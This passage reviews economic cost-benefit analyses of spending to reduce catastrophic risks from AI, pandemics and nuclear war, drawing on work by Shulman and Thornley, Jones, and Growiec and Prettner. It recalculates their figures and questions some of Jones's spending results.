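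They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, whether or not humanity later recovers. They use Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. Such an event would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

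Their programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The itemised costs total about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. The wastewater network accounts for $122 billion of this, and AI safety and governance for at most $10 billion.

Shulman and Thornley price the lives saved using the *value of a statistical life*. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million, and its range starts at $7 million. The table compares Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation with the one they consider more realistic.

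| | Cautious | More realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of global catastrophe over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average | 181,500 | About 917,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Value of the lives saved | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar, if the programme costs $400 billion | 1.6 | 20 |

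Even the cautious version of the case holds without counting benefits to later generations. About 80% of the years of life saved go to Americans already alive, and that share is worth $517 billion. The calculation also leaves out everyone in other countries and all smaller disasters.

The weakest number is the cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement. If the risk is only a tenth of what they assume and the programme removes the same share of it, the cautious benefit falls to $65 billion and the programme fails the test. The more realistic benefit falls to $805 billion, which is still twice the cost.

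The case for the pandemic measures is more secure because it doesn't require estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

When they made their estimates, they put spending on reducing catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year. Philanthropic funders now expect to give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026. At that rate, funders will spend as much as the programme's ten-year AI budget in under six years. AI safety may well deserve more than that budget, but the old spending figures are no longer evidence that it does.

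### Where a longtermist budget would go too far

Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument is too extreme to guide government policy. If losing all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice is justified for a tiny cut in extinction risk. A government that believed this might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund these measures. Voters wouldn't keep such a government in office, and Shulman and Thornley also see moral objections to forcing the policy on them.

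They add that the extreme policy would make humanity only slightly safer than one based on cost-benefit analysis, because the best ways to reduce existential risk also save enough present lives to justify their cost. Later measures add less because earlier ones have already removed much of the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories halve the first chance, and wastewater monitoring halves the second. Either measure alone cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the second measure cuts it by only another 0.25 points.

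For AI and pandemics, the case for safety spending seems to hold without the far future, because the same work protects present and future people. It is less convincing for refuges, where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild. Refuges would save few people now alive, so they might fail an ordinary cost-benefit test even if they did a lot for humanity's long-term survival. Shulman and Thornley would let governments count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, refuges could receive $1.65 billion a year.

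Some evidence suggests that people could come to care about the far future. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to win support by persuading people to care, and otherwise to keep to the cost-benefit limit in politics, including in private.

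### How much danger faster growth is worth

Cost-benefit analysis can also show how much extra risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In Jones's simplest model, AI raises growth to *g* a year but carries a yearly probability *δ* of killing everyone. If *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, it makes sense to keep using the AI as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*.

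For Americans, *v* = 6. If growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1%, running the AI for another year loses them the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption and gains them 10%, so they should continue. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should stop at once.

As people get richer, *v* rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (γ). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and consumption has to rise 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, *v* reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57%, so people should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction.

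Jones then considers a single gamble that either kills everyone immediately or permanently improves life. The table gives the highest risk worth taking when the alternative is never using the AI and growing at 2% a year.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption immediately | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
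| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth doesn't justify much risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption. Longer lives justify far more risk, so in Jones's model, as in Bostrom's, the strongest reason to hurry is the prospect of medical advances that extend life.

Giving later generations more weight can make people more or less cautious. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, every later generation gains too, and Jones finds that even a 90% risk can be acceptable with a low enough discount rate. This result depends heavily on the choice being between AI now and no AI ever. If people could wait, make the AI safer and get the same increase in life expectancy later, a longtermist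 would have little reason to take such a large risk. Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall, but his model doesn't include that option.

### What share of output to spend

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much people who care only about themselves should pay to reduce its risk. The best share of output, *s*, satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*,

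where *δ* is the remaining risk, *V* is the value of people's remaining lives in years of consumption, and *η* measures how effective spending is. If 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current level, *η* is 0.01. With a risk of 1% and lives worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

Jones's baseline of 15.8% of GDP a year, for a 1% risk of which half is avoidable, comes from a more detailed version that can be checked by hand. The risk arrives in ten years, when a typical person now aged 40 will have 30 years left instead of 40. The value of their life therefore falls from 180 years of consumption to 135, or about 122 after discounting. Removing all of the avoidable risk, half a percentage point, is worth 0.005 × 122, or about 0.61 years of income.

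For effectiveness, Jones assumes that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. If society spends a share *s* in each of the ten years, his condition for the best share becomes

2^(10*s*) = 4.23 × (1 − *s*)².

At *s* = 15.8%, both sides are about 3.0, which matches his answer. But spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. That is nearly four times what it gains, because removing two-thirds of the avoidable risk is worth only about 0.41 years of income.

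The reason appears to be that the equation compares ten years of spending with only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption divides the 4.23 by ten, so even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. Jones's other results seem to have the same problem. When he changes one assumption at a time, he reports optimal spending between 5.9% and 29.5% of GDP. The highest figure is for people who also care about one later generation as large as the present one. His average of 8.1% across ten million runs is probably too high, and zero should be the best answer in far more than a third of them.

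Some spending on AI safety could still be justified. If the risk is 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the corrected equation gives spending of 8.3% of GDP a year. Spending could also be much more effective than Jones assumes. Shulman and Thornley expect their programme to reduce risk by a tenth of a percentage point for about 1.4% of one year's American GDP, roughly twenty times the reduction Jones's assumption implies. This difference is the main reason their programme passes and his baseline fails.

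The first few billion dollars of safety spending would probably do much more per dollar than average, since a small field still has cheap projects left. Jones's curve also has diminishing returns, but they set in slowly, because society has to spend a whole year's GDP to remove half the avoidable risk. The curve may describe a vast programme better than it describes the next billion dollars, though neither paper measures how effective the spending is.

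As a rough comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the disease threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. At the same rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death would be worth about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. He doesn't claim that the response to Covid was the right size, but the comparison suggests that people will give up a lot for their own safety when a danger feels real.

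### When almost no risk is acceptable

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner make the strongest claims. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), they consider AI that can do every economically valuable task and eventually takes over the main decisions in society. If the AI's goals fit human welfare, growth rises from 1.75% a year to about 30%, but if they don't, everyone dies, either at once or later.

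In their preferred case, extra consumption loses value fairly quickly (γ = 1.5) and the discount rate is 3%. A planner acting for humanity should then allow such AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner should allow it only if extinction is at least 196 years away. With γ = 1, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction rises to 45%.

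The strict limit depends on the assumption that today's consumption is far above the level at which life stops being worth living. The results imply that it is about 47,000 times that level, so people have almost nothing to gain from more wealth. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with the six that Jones uses for Americans. Replacing 430 with six raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%, which is still well below the 50% risk that some researchers fear.

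Growiec and Prettner also ask what people would pay to make the AI completely safe. Even with γ = 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They would give up at least 10% to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later. Growiec and Prettner conclude from this that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

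Those percentages are a poor guide to a present-day budget. In an economy growing by 30% a year, people who give up seven-eighths of their consumption return to their original level in about seven years, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. Growth also never slows in the model, despite the physical limits discussed earlier. And the model includes no way for spending to reduce risk, so it can be used to estimate what complete safety would be worth, but not how much safety another billion dollars would buy.

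### A government's budget and one person's career

Someone who ignores later generations can still accept a large increase in public spending on safety. The case is strongest for pandemics, where governments can judge the benefit partly from past losses. For AI, the case depends on the risk being well above zero and on safety spending being more effective than Jones assumes.

The same reasoning limits the increase, since the government should stop once the next project would save fewer present lives than the money could save elsewhere. For example, Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion project that cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile if several countries shared the cost.

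Passing the test doesn't put safety ahead of growth either. Shulman and Thornley's programme returns about $20 per dollar on their more realistic figures, counting only benefits to Americans. Clancy estimated that science returns nearly $70 per dollar using the superforecasters' forecasts, counting benefits to people everywhere. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but both are well above $1, so a government could sensibly fund both safety and science. A donor who can fund only one still has to compare particular projects.

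A career in safety raises a further problem, because its benefits go almost entirely to other people. Suppose someone's work lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by one in a billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $1.8 million to Americans as a group and about half a cent to the person who did the work. Shulman and Thornley see this as one obstacle to getting governments to act, since most people would gain from a safer world but few would gain enough to work for one. They hope that people willing to make sacrifices for others, including longtermists, will do the campaigning. An egoist has no reason to take the job unless it pays well. Someone who cares about other people now alive does have a reason, but might do more for them by working on growth.
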